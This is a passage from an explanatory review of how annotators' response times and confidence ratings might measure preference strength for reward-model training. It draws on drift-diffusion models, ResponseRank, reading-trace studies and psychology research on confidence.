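Checking the condition requires the same person to choose between the same two options many times. This is feasible with snacks, but preference datasets for language models typically contain only one comparison per pair.

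### Estimators that use time

Li and colleagues built their estimator for a system that can ask one person many questions but has limited time to find the option that person likes best. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that its value is a weighted sum of them. For each pair of options, the system divides the average signed choice by the average decision time, then uses linear regression to find the weights that best fit these ratios. Because the boundary, a, is unknown, the system estimates the weights divided by a, which is enough to rank one person's options.

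The gain from using response times comes from strong preferences. In their analysis, the information in a choice is proportional to 1 − tanh²(av), where a is the boundary and v is the drift. With a boundary of 1, this falls from 0.071 at a drift of 2 to 0.010 at a drift of 3, so further choices add very little. For the estimator that uses response times, the corresponding quantity depends on the mean decision time, which falls only from 0.48 to 0.33. A system without response times could present near-ties, where choices are more informative, but people take longer over them and there is no way to identify those pairs in advance.

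The researchers tested the estimator on three datasets of choices about food. In one, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with the same reference snack, ten times per snack. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person's choices and response times, then used the fitted models to simulate answers to the system's questions. The estimator that used response times consistently found the best option more often than the one that used only choices. It did about as well when they didn't subtract non-decision time.

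The simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so these results show how much response times would help if the model were correct, but don't test whether it is. Li and colleagues caution that reliable times may be hard to get from crowdsourced workers, whose attention varies.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) adapts the idea to the kind of data used to train reward models, a fixed collection of comparisons in which the developer can't keep asking about one pair. Each pair has only one response time, so there is no average to divide by. The method therefore trains a separate model to predict the mean decision time for each pair.

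Let Y be the signed choice, T the observed decision time, t the predicted mean time and r the score difference that the reward model should learn. If the boundary is 1, r should equal the mean of Y divided by the mean time, which suggests a simple squared loss:

Simple loss = (Y − rt)²

Any error in the predicted time passes straight into the score. Suppose the true difference is 1, so that the mean signed choice and the mean time are both 0.76. If the time model predicts 0.91, which is 20% too high, the simple loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.83. The corrected loss adds a term that contains a rough first estimate of the score difference, r₀, which ordinary training on choices can supply:

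Corrected loss = (Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)²

The added term uses the gap between observed and predicted times to cancel most of the error. If r₀ is 1.1, or 10% too high, the same faulty time model now gives a score difference of 1.02. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the two original errors, so it is small if both are modest. For reward models that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward differences, while the error with response times grows only polynomially.

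In one simulation with a boundary of 2.5, the corrected loss cut the mean squared error in the estimated rewards from 20.2 to 10.1. The value lost by picking the wrong option fell by only about 18%. The smaller drop makes sense because a better estimate of how far apart two options are often leaves their order unchanged.

The most realistic experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images with their text prompts. An existing scoring model supplied the "true" value of each image, and the drift-diffusion model then generated both the choices and the response times, so the experiment used no human response times. The corrected loss again beat ordinary training.

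The method also assumes that everyone shares one reward function. The main analysis treats the boundary as known and fixes it at 1. When the boundary is unknown, the method recovers the reward divided by the boundary. That is harmless if the boundary is the same throughout, but if some annotators are more cautious than others, their preferences could appear milder than they are. Sawarni and colleagues also note that in language tasks, non-decision time may depend on the text.

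Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, seek a reward model that can adapt to a new person from a small set of that person's choices, without retraining. They prove that a simple transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can't always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. They report that adding response times solves the problem.

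The proof covers a single-layer network that averages the examples and applies a fixed linear rule to the result. Under Sun and colleagues' assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could learn the new person's preferences from enough choices, so the choices contain the information but this network can't extract it. Response times may help because they make the task linear, as they do in Li and colleagues' work. The theorem doesn't show that developers in general need response times to learn from new people.

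### ResponseRank

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only the order of response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator. If she takes 20 seconds over one pair and 40 over another, the method treats her first preference as stronger, but not necessarily twice as strong.

During training, the method ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and places an imaginary comparison with a score gap of zero at the end. The loss is low when the model's score gaps are positive and follow the ranking. For a group of two, where s is the gap on the fast pair and u is the gap on the slow pair, the loss is

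−log [e^s / (e^s + e^u + 1)] − log [e^u / (e^u + 1)]

If both gaps are 1, the loss is 1.18. Raising the fast pair's gap to 2 lowers the loss to 0.72, while raising the slow pair's gap to 2 instead increases the loss to 1.53. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would fall by the same amount in both cases. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary loss, so developers can mix comparisons that have response times with ones that don't.

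Kaufmann and colleagues first tried ResponseRank on simulated annotators who worked at different speeds. They measured how often the reward model predicted the right choice and how well the sizes of its score gaps correlated with the sizes of the true differences in value. ResponseRank matched the ordinary method with 61% to 83% as much data. The advantage was smallest when the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times, because those times were the noisiest.

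These simulations also show how much differences in annotators' speed matter. A rival method that converted response times directly into score gaps, without allowing for these differences, did worse than ignoring time altogether. ResponseRank was only slightly better than the ordinary method when it ranked everyone's times together instead of in groups.

They then used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI responses, with four of them judging each pair. They trained reward models with three signals of preference strength and tested them on RewardBench 2, a successor to the benchmark that Nvidia used. Each figure below is relative to ordinary training, over 30 runs with different splits of the data.

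| Signal used for ranking | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Response time | Performed poorly |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | +0.6 points (p = 0.414) |
| Agreement among the four annotators | +3.0 points |

The p-value for stated strength means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because people's reports of their own preference strength are noisy, and because the method can only rank comparisons that have different labels, and the unbalanced labels left few of these.

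The researchers attribute the failure of response time to the annotation procedure. Besides choosing a response, MultiPref's annotators had to say how strong their preference was, judge the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justify their answers, so the recorded time includes much more than the choice. An annotator who decided at once but wrote a careful justification would look undecided. The researchers think that response time could still work with a simpler procedure.

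The way response times were grouped may also have been a problem. The paper's main text describes grouping them by annotator, while a figure caption describes eight groups based on length. Grouping only by annotator would make preferences between long answers look weak because those answers take longer to read, while grouping only by length would make slow readers' preferences look weak.

In a control experiment, a reward model trained on randomly ranked comparisons still predicted held-out MultiPref choices better than one trained with the main version of ordinary training. The ranking loss seems to reduce overfitting even when the ranking is meaningless, so better predictions on MultiPref are weak evidence that a signal contains information about preference strength. Random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2, which makes the three-point gain from agreement there more convincing.

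Annotators can agree about something as minor as a spelling error, so agreement isn't the same as intensity. Agreement does help identify labels that other people would repeat, and that alone could explain a higher score on a benchmark with known answers.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested ResponseRank on three simulated robots and a driving task, using the true difference in task reward, rather than response times, as the signal of preference strength. The reward models generally became more accurate and the resulting behaviour improved, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

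### How annotators spend their time

Response latency alone doesn't show what an annotator was doing before she chose. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how annotators read 1,000 pairs of AI responses, in a dataset called PreferRead. Each pair went to three of the 300 people recruited online. The screen blurred all text except what was under the mouse cursor, so the software could log which words each person read, for how long and in what order.

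Two of the three measures that would lengthen a response time went with disagreement, and one went with agreement:

- Slow reading. Annotators who disagreed spent an average of 338 milliseconds per word on the responses, compared with 315 for those who agreed.
- Going back and forth. Some annotators moved between the two responses at least twice before choosing. This was more common among those who disagreed.
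- Re-reading. Annotators returned to a part they had already read in 54% of cases. This was more common among those who agreed.

In the drift-diffusion model, a weak preference makes people slow and inconsistent, which seems to fit the slow reading and going back and forth in this study. Caution makes them slow but consistent, which fits re-reading. Annotators most often re-read the response they went on to choose, and de Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. The match is loose, because the study measured agreement between people, while the model describes one person's consistency. All three habits add time, so a developer couldn't tell a hesitant annotator from a thorough one by the total time alone.

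The differences are also small next to the effect of length. The two responses in a pair totalled 272 words on average, so a 7% slower pace adds about as much time as reading 20 more words. Individual response lengths had a standard deviation of more than 80 words, so variation in length would hide most of the signal in raw response times.

The statistical tests treat comparisons between annotators as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Each person judged ten pairs, and each judgment counted in comparisons with two other annotators. Overall agreement was low, at 0.25, where zero is chance. Moving a mouse over blurred text is also slower than normal reading, as several participants in a pilot study complained.

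PreferRead raises a more basic difficulty for the estimators, which assume that a person takes in both options before starting to weigh them. On that assumption, a developer can subtract the time spent taking them in from the total. That time is a second or two at most for snacks but about a minute for a few hundred words of text, so even a small error in estimating it could exceed the decision time.

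The two stages may not be separate. Annotators skipped more words towards the end of a response, and they skipped more words in the response they rejected (22 on average) than in the one they chose (16). De Langis and colleagues infer that people often decide partway through the text. The time then depends on where the decisive sentence appears. If an answer gives dangerous advice in its first line, an annotator can reject it in seconds. If the same advice comes in the last line, she will take much longer to find it, or she will stop reading before she reaches it and quickly choose the wrong answer.

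Even a perfect estimate of the drift would describe only how the options looked to the annotator at the time. If she thinks Zuma is still president of South Africa, for example, her drift towards the wrong answer is large.

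## What does a confidence rating measure?

A developer can also ask the annotator how sure she is, which seems more direct than timing her. Her answer is hard to check because a preference, such as for one snack over another, has no correct answer to compare it with. In a quiz, researchers can make that comparison. If someone is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right.

Psychologists get round this by comparing judgments made by the same person. They ask her to rate each option separately, or bid money for it, and also to choose between options in pairs. Her choice is consistent if she picks the option she valued more highly. Researchers can then see whether her confident choices are more consistent than her hesitant ones, and what else makes her confident.

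### Agreement with one's own values

In *Confidence in value-based choice* (2012), De Martino, Fleming and colleagues had people choose between snacks and report their confidence in each choice. They explain these reports with a model in which confidence reflects how the evidence develops during the decision.

The basic drift-diffusion model needs a change to account for confidence, because the evidence is always at one of the two boundaries when a person chooses, whether the decision was close or easy. *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (Brus, Aebersold and colleagues, 2021) describes a common solution, which gives each option its own running total of evidence. The totals race towards a boundary, and confidence is the distance the losing total still had to go when the winner arrived. If the boundary is at 10, confidence is 8 when the loser has reached 2, but only 1 when it has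 reached 9. The loser tends to get closer in a long race, so slow choices should come with low confidence, as they did in the study's data.

On this account, a confidence rating estimates whether a choice fits the person's own values. Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020), in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, provide some support. They asked 31 hungry people to bid for snacks and then choose between two at a time. People's choices were more consistent with their bids when they were more confident, including when they had to pick the snack they would rather avoid. A separate group of 32 people showed the same pattern when judging which of two circles contained more dots, a question that has a right answer.

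So confidence reflects more than a passing feeling. But the snack experiment used the person's own bid as the standard, which can be mistaken. Someone who bids high for a snack because she has confused it with another will choose it consistently and confidently.

### Certainty about each option

A person can also be unsure how much she values an option in the first place. This is value certainty, and it should affect her confidence in a choice. Suppose she values each option on a scale from 0 to 100, with some uncertainty around each estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that A really is better for her is

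P(A is better) = Φ(d / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here d is the difference between her two estimates, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of their errors, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Three cases show how difference and uncertainty trade off:

| Difference in value | Standard deviation for each option | Chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 20 | 64% |
| 40 | 20 | 92% |

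She should be equally confident in the first and last cases, although the difference in value is four times as large in the last. Even if her confidence ratings followed this formula perfectly, we could not infer preference intensity from them without also knowing how certain she was about each option.

Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, tested whether people can report value certainty. They showed 37 students pictures of 200 snacks, three times each, and asked, "How pleased would you be to eat this?" and then, "How sure are you about that?" Students' pleasure ratings varied less for snacks they said they were surer about, but the typical correlation was modest, at −0.245. Average certainty rose from 4.67 to 4.84 on a six-point scale over the three rounds, which could be due to chance.

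In a second experiment, 50 people recruited online rated snacks in the same way and also made 100 choices between pairs, all meant to be difficult. After each choice they answered, "Are you sure about your choice?" on a slider. (The researchers excluded 11 people from the first experiment and six from the second for not doing the tasks properly.) Confidence rose with the difference in value between the two snacks (standardized coefficient 0.276) and, more weakly, with the person's combined certainty about them (0.068).

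In an analysis that separated the two snacks, certainty about the chosen snack predicted confidence (0.132), but certainty about the rejected one had no reliable effect. The formula above treats the two alike, so people seem to do something simpler than work out the chance that they are right. Liking may partly explain the result, because people were more certain about snacks they rated highly and the analysis didn't adjust for how much they liked the chosen snack.

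People also tended to choose the snack whose value they were more certain about. Certainty alone predicted 59% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference in value predicted 77%, and adding certainty left that figure unchanged, though certainty had a small separate effect. An annotator might likewise favour the answer she finds easier to judge.

Brain scans haven't settled what confidence reflects either. De Martino and colleagues found activity related to confidence in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that also responds to value. *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning*, a later study from the same laboratory, found that certainty about the value of each option, especially the chosen one, feeds into confidence in the choice. It suggests that the activity in the first study may mainly have reflected certainty about the options,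 which that study didn't measure.

### Attention and liking

Brus and colleagues measured people's uncertainty by how much their ratings varied, without asking them to report it. They had 33 people rate snacks twice, without telling them beforehand about the second round. The participants then chose between pairs of snacks, with an incentive to pick the one they preferred, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The table gives the standardized effects, which can be compared within a column but not between columns because the two analyses use different units.

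| | Effect on consistency of choice | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger difference in value | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| More variable ratings | −0.15 | No reliable effect |
| Higher total value of the two snacks | No reliable effect | 0.28 |

People chose less consistently between snacks they had rated erratically, but were no less confident. They were more confident when they liked both snacks, although their choices were no more consistent.

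Part of the effect on consistency may come from how consistency was measured. A choice counted as consistent if the person chose the snack with the higher average rating, but when someone's two ratings of a snack are far apart, the average is a poorer guide to how much she likes it. Some of her "inconsistent" choices may reflect inaccurate ratings, but that doesn't explain why confidence did not fall.

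The results seem to conflict with Lee and Coricelli's, but the two studies measured uncertainty differently. In Lee and Coricelli's data, people's reported certainty was only loosely related to how steady their ratings were. Both findings could hold if confidence in a choice follows how certain people feel about the options rather than how stable their valuations are. Liking could also explain the link between felt certainty and confidence, since Brus and colleagues adjusted for it and Lee and Coricelli didn't.

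Brus and colleagues connect confidence to attention instead. Their model includes a number for how much effort a person makes to keep one option in mind while looking at the other. It runs from zero, where she ignores the option she isn't looking at, to one, where she gives both full weight. Earlier models usually kept this number fixed for each person, but Brus and colleagues let it change from choice to choice and found that confidence was related to these changes. Confidence was also related to noise in comparing the two options' values, but not to noise in forming those values. The model estimates this effort from choices, response times and eye movements, so the finding depends on the model being roughly right.

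Attention depends on the question people are asked. In the experiment by Sepulveda and colleagues, people looked longer at the better snack when asked which one they wanted, and at the worse snack when asked which one they wanted to avoid. The researchers report that the goal of the task also affected confidence. An annotator asked to pick the worse of two answers might therefore give different confidence ratings from one asked to pick the better, even if they agree on how good both answers are.

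The effect of liking is the most troublesome one for using confidence ratings in training. It also appears when people learn the value of options by trial and error. *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* found that confidence was best explained by the difference in value between the two options plus the value of the chosen one. If the same is true of text, annotators will report more confidence when choosing between two excellent answers than between two poor ones, even when the gap in quality is the same.

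### Clarity and correctness

In 2007, the psychologists Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker separated two ways of being certain about an attitude, which is a person's evaluation of something such as a product or policy. *Values and attitude certainty* (2022), which builds on their work, defines the first, clarity, as the sense that one truly knows one's own attitude, and the second, correctness, as the sense that the attitude is valid.

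The experiences that make an attitude clearer differ from those that make it seem more correct. According to *Values and attitude certainty*, repeatedly stating an attitude or being listened to makes it clearer but doesn't make it seem more correct. Learning that other people agree has a greater effect on how correct it seems. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, describes how Petrocelli and colleagues told undergraduates that either a majority or a minority of students shared their opinion of a new university policy. Those who believed they were in the majority felt more certain.

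*Values and attitude certainty* reports another influence on confidence, the belief that one's thoughts are based on important values. In one experiment, 190 undergraduates read an editorial against civil rights policies and wrote down their thoughts. A computer then used made-up scores to tell some of them that their thoughts were strongly based on their important values, and others that they were weakly based on them. People given the high score reported a clarity of 6.36 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.57 for those given the low score and 5.59 for those given none. The three groups' opinions of the policies did not differ.

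Correctness also rose, from 5.18 with the low score to 5.57 with the high one, but the increase was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that the feedback raised clarity, which still rose after the researchers adjusted for correctness. It is weaker evidence that the feedback did not affect correctness.

A single question such as "How confident are you?" mixes clarity with correctness. Suppose an annotator compares a gentle and a blunt reply to a grieving user. She knows she would want the blunt one but doubts that it is the right reply to teach a model, so her clarity is 9 out of 9 and her correctness is 5. Another annotator has heard that counsellors favour the gentle reply. He thinks it is the right one to prefer but isn't sure that he does prefer it, so his clarity is 5 and his correctness is 9. If both annotators average the two feelings, they will each report 7.

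When people rate their confidence, they may report only how clear they are about their preference, or only how correct they think it is. *Values and attitude certainty* notes that clarity and correctness have separate influences on general ratings of certainty. The weight of each could easily change with the task. An annotator who has judged hundreds of similar pairs may become clearer about her tastes without having any more reason to think them right. If the interface shows her how others voted, she may instead become more sure that she is right.

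In this research, correctness is a feeling about the evidence, not a measure of its quality. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* reports that people are more certain when their information is consistent and comes from direct experience. In one of the studies it describes, people were more confident about which of two peanut butters they preferred after tasting them than after reading the packaging. That is reasonable, but the paper also argues that certainty grows with the amount of information people think they have, whatever the true amount. A long answer full of dates and figures could therefore make an annotator more confident in choosing it, even if she hasn't checked any of them.

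### People who are always sure

Some people tend to be more certain of their attitudes than others, whatever the topic. In *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty*, DeMarree, Petty and colleagues (2020) asked people how certain they were of their attitudes towards a range of unrelated things. Those who were certain about one set tended to be certain about another. This tendency was fairly stable over time and only partly overlapped with confidence in other kinds of judgment, such as answers to factual questions. The five studies had 106,050 participants in total, but one sample came from an online "confidence quiz" on a popular book's website, and the people who chose to take it may not be typical.

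Confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to the judgment. DeMarree and colleagues cite experiments in which making people feel happy or powerful increased their certainty about whatever they were thinking of at the time.

A developer who pools raw confidence ratings gives extra influence to annotators who are generally sure of themselves. One remedy is to put everyone's ratings on a common scale, as the psychologist Koriat and his colleagues did in studies of opinions and preferences. Suppose one annotator's ratings average 90 with a standard deviation of 5, and another's average 60 with a standard deviation of 15. A 95 from the first and a 75 from the second are each one standard deviation above that annotator's average, so the developer would treat them as equal.

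Rescaling also removes differences between people that should count. A doctor who judges medical answers may be surer than a layperson for good reason. DeMarree and colleagues found that a person's general level of certainty helped predict how closely attitudes matched intentions and reported behaviour, so it isn't just a habit of choosing high ratings. Rescaling also needs many ratings from each person, and it doesn't work for an annotator who marks "high" every time.

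### Confidence questions in preference datasets

Preference datasets don't always include a confidence question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, used only a five-point preference scale and optional notes. Two other projects from 2026 collected confidence ratings, using the same three levels for different purposes.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) studies how people informally try out language models to see which they like. Six annotators each compared 12 pairs of answers to coding questions, gave an overall preference and marked their confidence as low, medium or high. They were told to choose the answer that would better suit a user described to them, and not to judge correctness. Their ratings therefore measured confidence about someone else's preferences. An annotator could be sure which answer she herself preferred and still mark "low" because she couldn't picture the user.

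*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 annotators compare long research reports written by AI systems, with at least three people judging each pair. Annotators had to pick one report and explain why in a sentence or more, and could also mark a field labelled "Confidence" as low, medium or high. The researchers used this field only to find low-confidence pairs for another round of annotation. This use is cautious because it doesn't require confidence to measure anything precisely. However, it can't catch confident mistakes, which are corrected only if the other annotators outvote them.

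*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) proposes a more elaborate interface with two sliders for each answer, one for how much the annotator supports it and one for how much she opposes it. The two can't add up to more than 100%, and the software displays the remainder as hesitation. In the guidelines' examples, an uncertain annotator gives 30% support and 20% opposition, which leaves 50% hesitation, while a neutral one gives 40% to each, which leaves 20%. An ordinary scale would probably record a tie in both cases.

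Because annotators set the sliders separately for each answer, hesitation is closer to value certainty than to confidence in the choice. But hesitation also limits how much support an annotator can give. With 50% hesitation, she can't give more than 50% support, so she can't report that an answer seems excellent but that she is far from sure.

### Turning confidence into a score gap

Reward models can learn from confidence through soft labels. Ordinary training treats the annotator's choice as certain. A soft label replaces that certainty with a target probability, q. If she picks A and says she is 75% sure, the target is a 75% chance that A is better. With Δ again standing for the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, the loss becomes

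Soft-label loss = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)

When q is 1, the second term disappears and this is the ordinary loss. For any smaller value, the slope of the loss is σ(Δ) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals q. Solving for the score gap gives

Δ = log(q / (1 − q))

| Confidence q | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

A practical advantage of soft labels is that they limit the gap between the two scores, which the ordinary loss on a single comparison always pushes further apart. If annotators' confidence accurately estimates the chance that a choice is right, the reward model also learns sensible probabilities.

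Converting those probabilities into differences in value can misrepresent how much each choice matters. An annotator who is 95% sure that she slightly prefers the answer without the spelling error produces a gap of 2.94. If she is only 75% sure which of two medicine doses is safe, the gap is 1.10, even though the dose matters far more. When the developer later trains a language model to earn higher scores, correcting the spelling raises its score more than two and a half times as much as correcting the dose. This would happen even if the ratings were perfectly honest and accurate. The pairs in the earlier table with differences of 10 and 40 would both get a gap of about 2.5, because the chance that A is better is 92% in each.

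Small differences in how people use the scale also have large effects near the top. Moving from 95% to 99% adds 1.65 to the gap, more than the 1.39 added by moving from 50% to 80%, yet few people can tell whether they are 95% or 99% confident. If annotators mark only low, medium or high, the developer must choose a number for "high", and the annotators' surest preferences get a gap of 2.94 if that number is 95% or 4.60 if it is 99%. Weighting the loss by confidence is less sensitive, since a change from 0.95 to 0.99 hardly alters a comparison's influence.

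In recent work on reward models, soft labels often come from annotators' votes rather than their confidence. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sets the label to the share of annotators who preferred an answer, so three votes out of four give 0.75. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also uses vote shares, on four datasets with at least two annotators for each answer. In one of these datasets, the annotators are reward models. With two annotators, the label can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

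A vote share of 0.75 and a confidence of 75% lead to the same score gap, but they describe different situations. Suppose four annotators all choose A and each is 75% sure. The vote share is 1 and their average confidence is 0.75. If instead three choose A, one chooses B and all four are certain, the vote share is 0.75 and their average confidence is 1. In the first case, the same annotators may need more information or more time to think. In the second, more annotators would help establish how divided people are.

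## Do these signals predict the same answer when the question is asked again?

Another way to test these signals is to have an annotator judge the same pairs again. If strong labels, high confidence and quick choices go with firm preferences, she should repeat those choices more often than her other ones.

In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, repeat answers agreed with the original ones on 73.9% of "much better" pairs and 58.6% of "slightly better" pairs. If the 75 comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time (z ≈ 1.4). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −7 to 37 percentage points.

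The comparisons weren't independent, because they came from only ten people. If a few decisive participants supplied most of the "much better" labels and also tended to give the same answer when asked again, the gap in consistency between labels would reflect a difference between people. The labels might then not predict which answers any one person would repeat.

The stronger label would also show more agreement in this test even if all the ratings were equally unsteady. The scale included "about the same", and a repeat counted as agreement only if the participant preferred the same answer again. If a rating moves one step towards the other answer, "slightly better" becomes "about the same" and counts as a failure, while "much better" becomes "slightly better" and still counts as agreement.

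### How much disagreement noise produces

People can also give different answers without changing their minds. Suppose an annotator's preference stays fixed but her choices are noisy, as in the Bradley–Terry and drift-diffusion models. She picks A with probability p each time, independently of what she picked before. She agrees with herself if she picks A twice or B twice, so

Test–retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

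When p is 0.88, which corresponds to a score difference of two, she agrees with herself 79% of the time. When p is 0.60, she does so only 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses, even though she prefers A. If we ignore ties, values of p of about 0.85 and 0.71 would produce the two rates in the memory study. The whole pattern would follow if people used "much better" for pairs on which their choices were less noisy, without anyone thinking further about the answers.

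The same formula helps in judging reward models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% agreement on "much better" pairs. But 73.9% isn't necessarily the highest accuracy a model could reach, because a person's earlier choice is itself a noisy predictor of her later one. If p were 0.85 on every pair, a model that always named the more likely answer would be right 85% of the time. If people were instead certain about some pairs and chose at random on the rest, the limit would be about 74%. The repeat data can't show where the limit lies between these two figures.

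The chance that the annotator repeats a choice also depends on which option she chose. If she picks A with probability p = 0.88, she will repeat a choice of A 88% of the time but a choice of B only 12% of the time. A signal could therefore predict repetition by identifying either the pairs she finds close or the occasions when she picked the option she usually rejects.

### Slow choices and later reversals

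Response latency seems to predict whether people will give the same answer again. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) analysed two experiments in which people faced the same choices twice in one session. In one, 39 people decided 138 times between a sure amount of money and a 50/50 gamble, then went through all the problems again. Choices they later reversed had taken 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. In the other, 41 people chose between $25 immediately and a larger sum later. Reversed choices had taken 1.36 seconds and repeated ones 1.17, a smaller difference, perhaps partly because people had only three seconds to answer.

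Slower choices were more likely to be reversed, even after the researchers adjusted for the estimated difference in value between the options. Some link was expected without that adjustment, because close choices are both slow and easily reversed. Konovalov and Krajbich offer two explanations for the link that remained. First, the estimate is only approximate, and the same problem may feel harder on one occasion than on another. Second, people may start with a leaning. Someone who usually gambles starts closer to the boundary for gambling, so she needs more evidence, and therefore more time, to pick the safe option. Her slow choices will tend to be the ones that go against her usual leaning, which she is more likely to reverse when asked again.

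In the drift-diffusion model, people rarely take long to choose unless the options are close in value. They can choose quickly at any strength of preference, because noise sometimes carries the evidence to a boundary almost immediately. A slow choice is therefore better evidence of a weak preference than a fast choice is of a strong one. On this reasoning, a developer would have a better case for down-weighting slow choices than for up-weighting fast ones, provided the extra time didn't come from caution or reading a long text.

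Latency can also help predict how people will answer other questions. In another experiment by Konovalov and Krajbich, 61 people were first offered the same gamble, with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $7.50, and 44 turned it down. Those 44 made the same choice, but the ones who took longer to refuse tended to show less aversion to losses over all 30 of their choices (a rank correlation of 0.43). This is better evidence about preference intensity than a repeated question gives, because people can't answer a new problem by remembering their earlier answer.

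These decisions took one to three seconds on average, and Konovalov and Krajbich caution that the results may not extend to slower, more complex ones. In slower decisions, a long response time may reflect careful thought, and the choice could be more stable than a quick one. Comparing AI responses is one of these slower decisions because it involves reading hundreds of words. The experiments also repeated each choice within a single session, so they don't show whether latency predicts what people will choose a week later.

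### Confidence as a forecast

Confidence also predicts whether people repeat a choice. *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions* (Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2017) found that people who had reported low confidence in a choice were more likely to change their minds when they faced it again. The effect was stronger in people whose confidence reports were more accurate. The researchers conclude that people draw on their confidence when they later revise a decision.

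That may be true, but noise would produce the same basic pattern. An annotator who picks A 60% of the time will probably feel unsure, and she will also change her answer often, whether or not she remembers feeling unsure. The link between low confidence and changed answers would also be strongest in people whose ratings best reflect how close the choice was.

In Asher Koriat's self-consistency model, a person's confidence in an answer is a prediction of whether she would give it again. Koriat and Adiv (2011) apply the model to opinions in *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments*. They assume that a person has a large pool of considerations for and against something such as the death penalty, and draws a few from memory each time someone asks her opinion. In their simulation, she draws at most seven and stops early if three in a row point the same way. The majority determines her answer.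 Her confidence reflects how consistently the considerations agreed, and her response time reflects how many she had to draw.

Suppose 70% of her considerations favour the death penalty. In a full sample of seven, there is a 33% chance that at least six will favour it, but only a 0.4% chance that at least six will oppose it. In the simulation, she comes out in favour about 86% of the time. When she comes out against, she has usually drawn a divided sample, so she answers slowly and with low confidence. The theory therefore predicts that people will be less sure of their unusual answers than of their usual ones on the same issue.

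Koriat and Adiv asked 41 psychology students seven times over two days whether they favoured or opposed each of 50 controversial items. The answer buttons appeared only after the students clicked to show they had finished reading an item, so the response time excluded most of the reading time. After each answer, the students rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then grouped the first-round answers by how often the same student repeated them in the other six rounds.

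| First-round measure | Answer repeated at least three times | Answer repeated at most twice |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, all items | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Confidence, without items that a student always answered the same way | 68.6 | 53.7 |
| Response time, all items | 2.80 s | 4.57 s |
| Response time, without items that a student always answered the same way | 3.83 s | 4.49 s |

Confidence separated the two groups even on questions where the student's answer varied. Response time separated them less clearly, and the difference in the last row is not statistically significant. Much of response time's predictive power came from identifying questions a student would always answer the same way.

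Students repeated their first answer 94% of the time, but many must have remembered it, since there were seven rounds in two days. Koriat and Adiv acknowledge that confidence might itself lead people to repeat an answer, for example because they feel more committed to it, and that this is hard to rule out. They therefore also looked at agreement between students in the first round, when students had no earlier answers to remember and couldn't see each other's. On the 46 items that divided the students, those who gave the majority answer reported an average confidence of 77.8, compared with 62.3 for the minority. Koriat and Adiv infer that people draw on a largely shared pool of considerations, and that a minority answer often comes from an untypical sample of them.

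If this account is right, a person's confidence is an estimate of whether another sample from the same pool would lead to the same answer. That makes it a good predictor of whether the answer will persist, as long as the pool stays the same. Reflection can change the pool by adding facts and arguments that the person didn't have before. The annotator who was wrong about Zuma could correctly predict that she would choose the same answer again, but only until a news report changed her pool.

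### Asking people or observing them

Confidence ratings are self-reports, while response latency is observed. J. N. Bassili compared these two kinds of measurement in a 1996 study of attitudes, which Miller and Peterson describe in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength* (2004). He measured how extreme people's attitudes were, how ambivalent they were, and how easily they came to mind, each by both self-report and observation. To measure how easily an opinion comes to mind, for example, a researcher can ask people how quickly they think of it or can time their answer. An index of the three observed measures was a better predictor of whether attitudes would stay stable and resist counterarguments than an index of the three self-reports.

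Bassili's study doesn't show that latency is a better predictor than a confidence rating. Latency contributed to only one of the three observed measures, and the self-reports in the comparison didn't include certainty, which Bassili thought could be measured only by asking people. Other researchers cite the same study as evidence that people's stated certainty is associated with stability.

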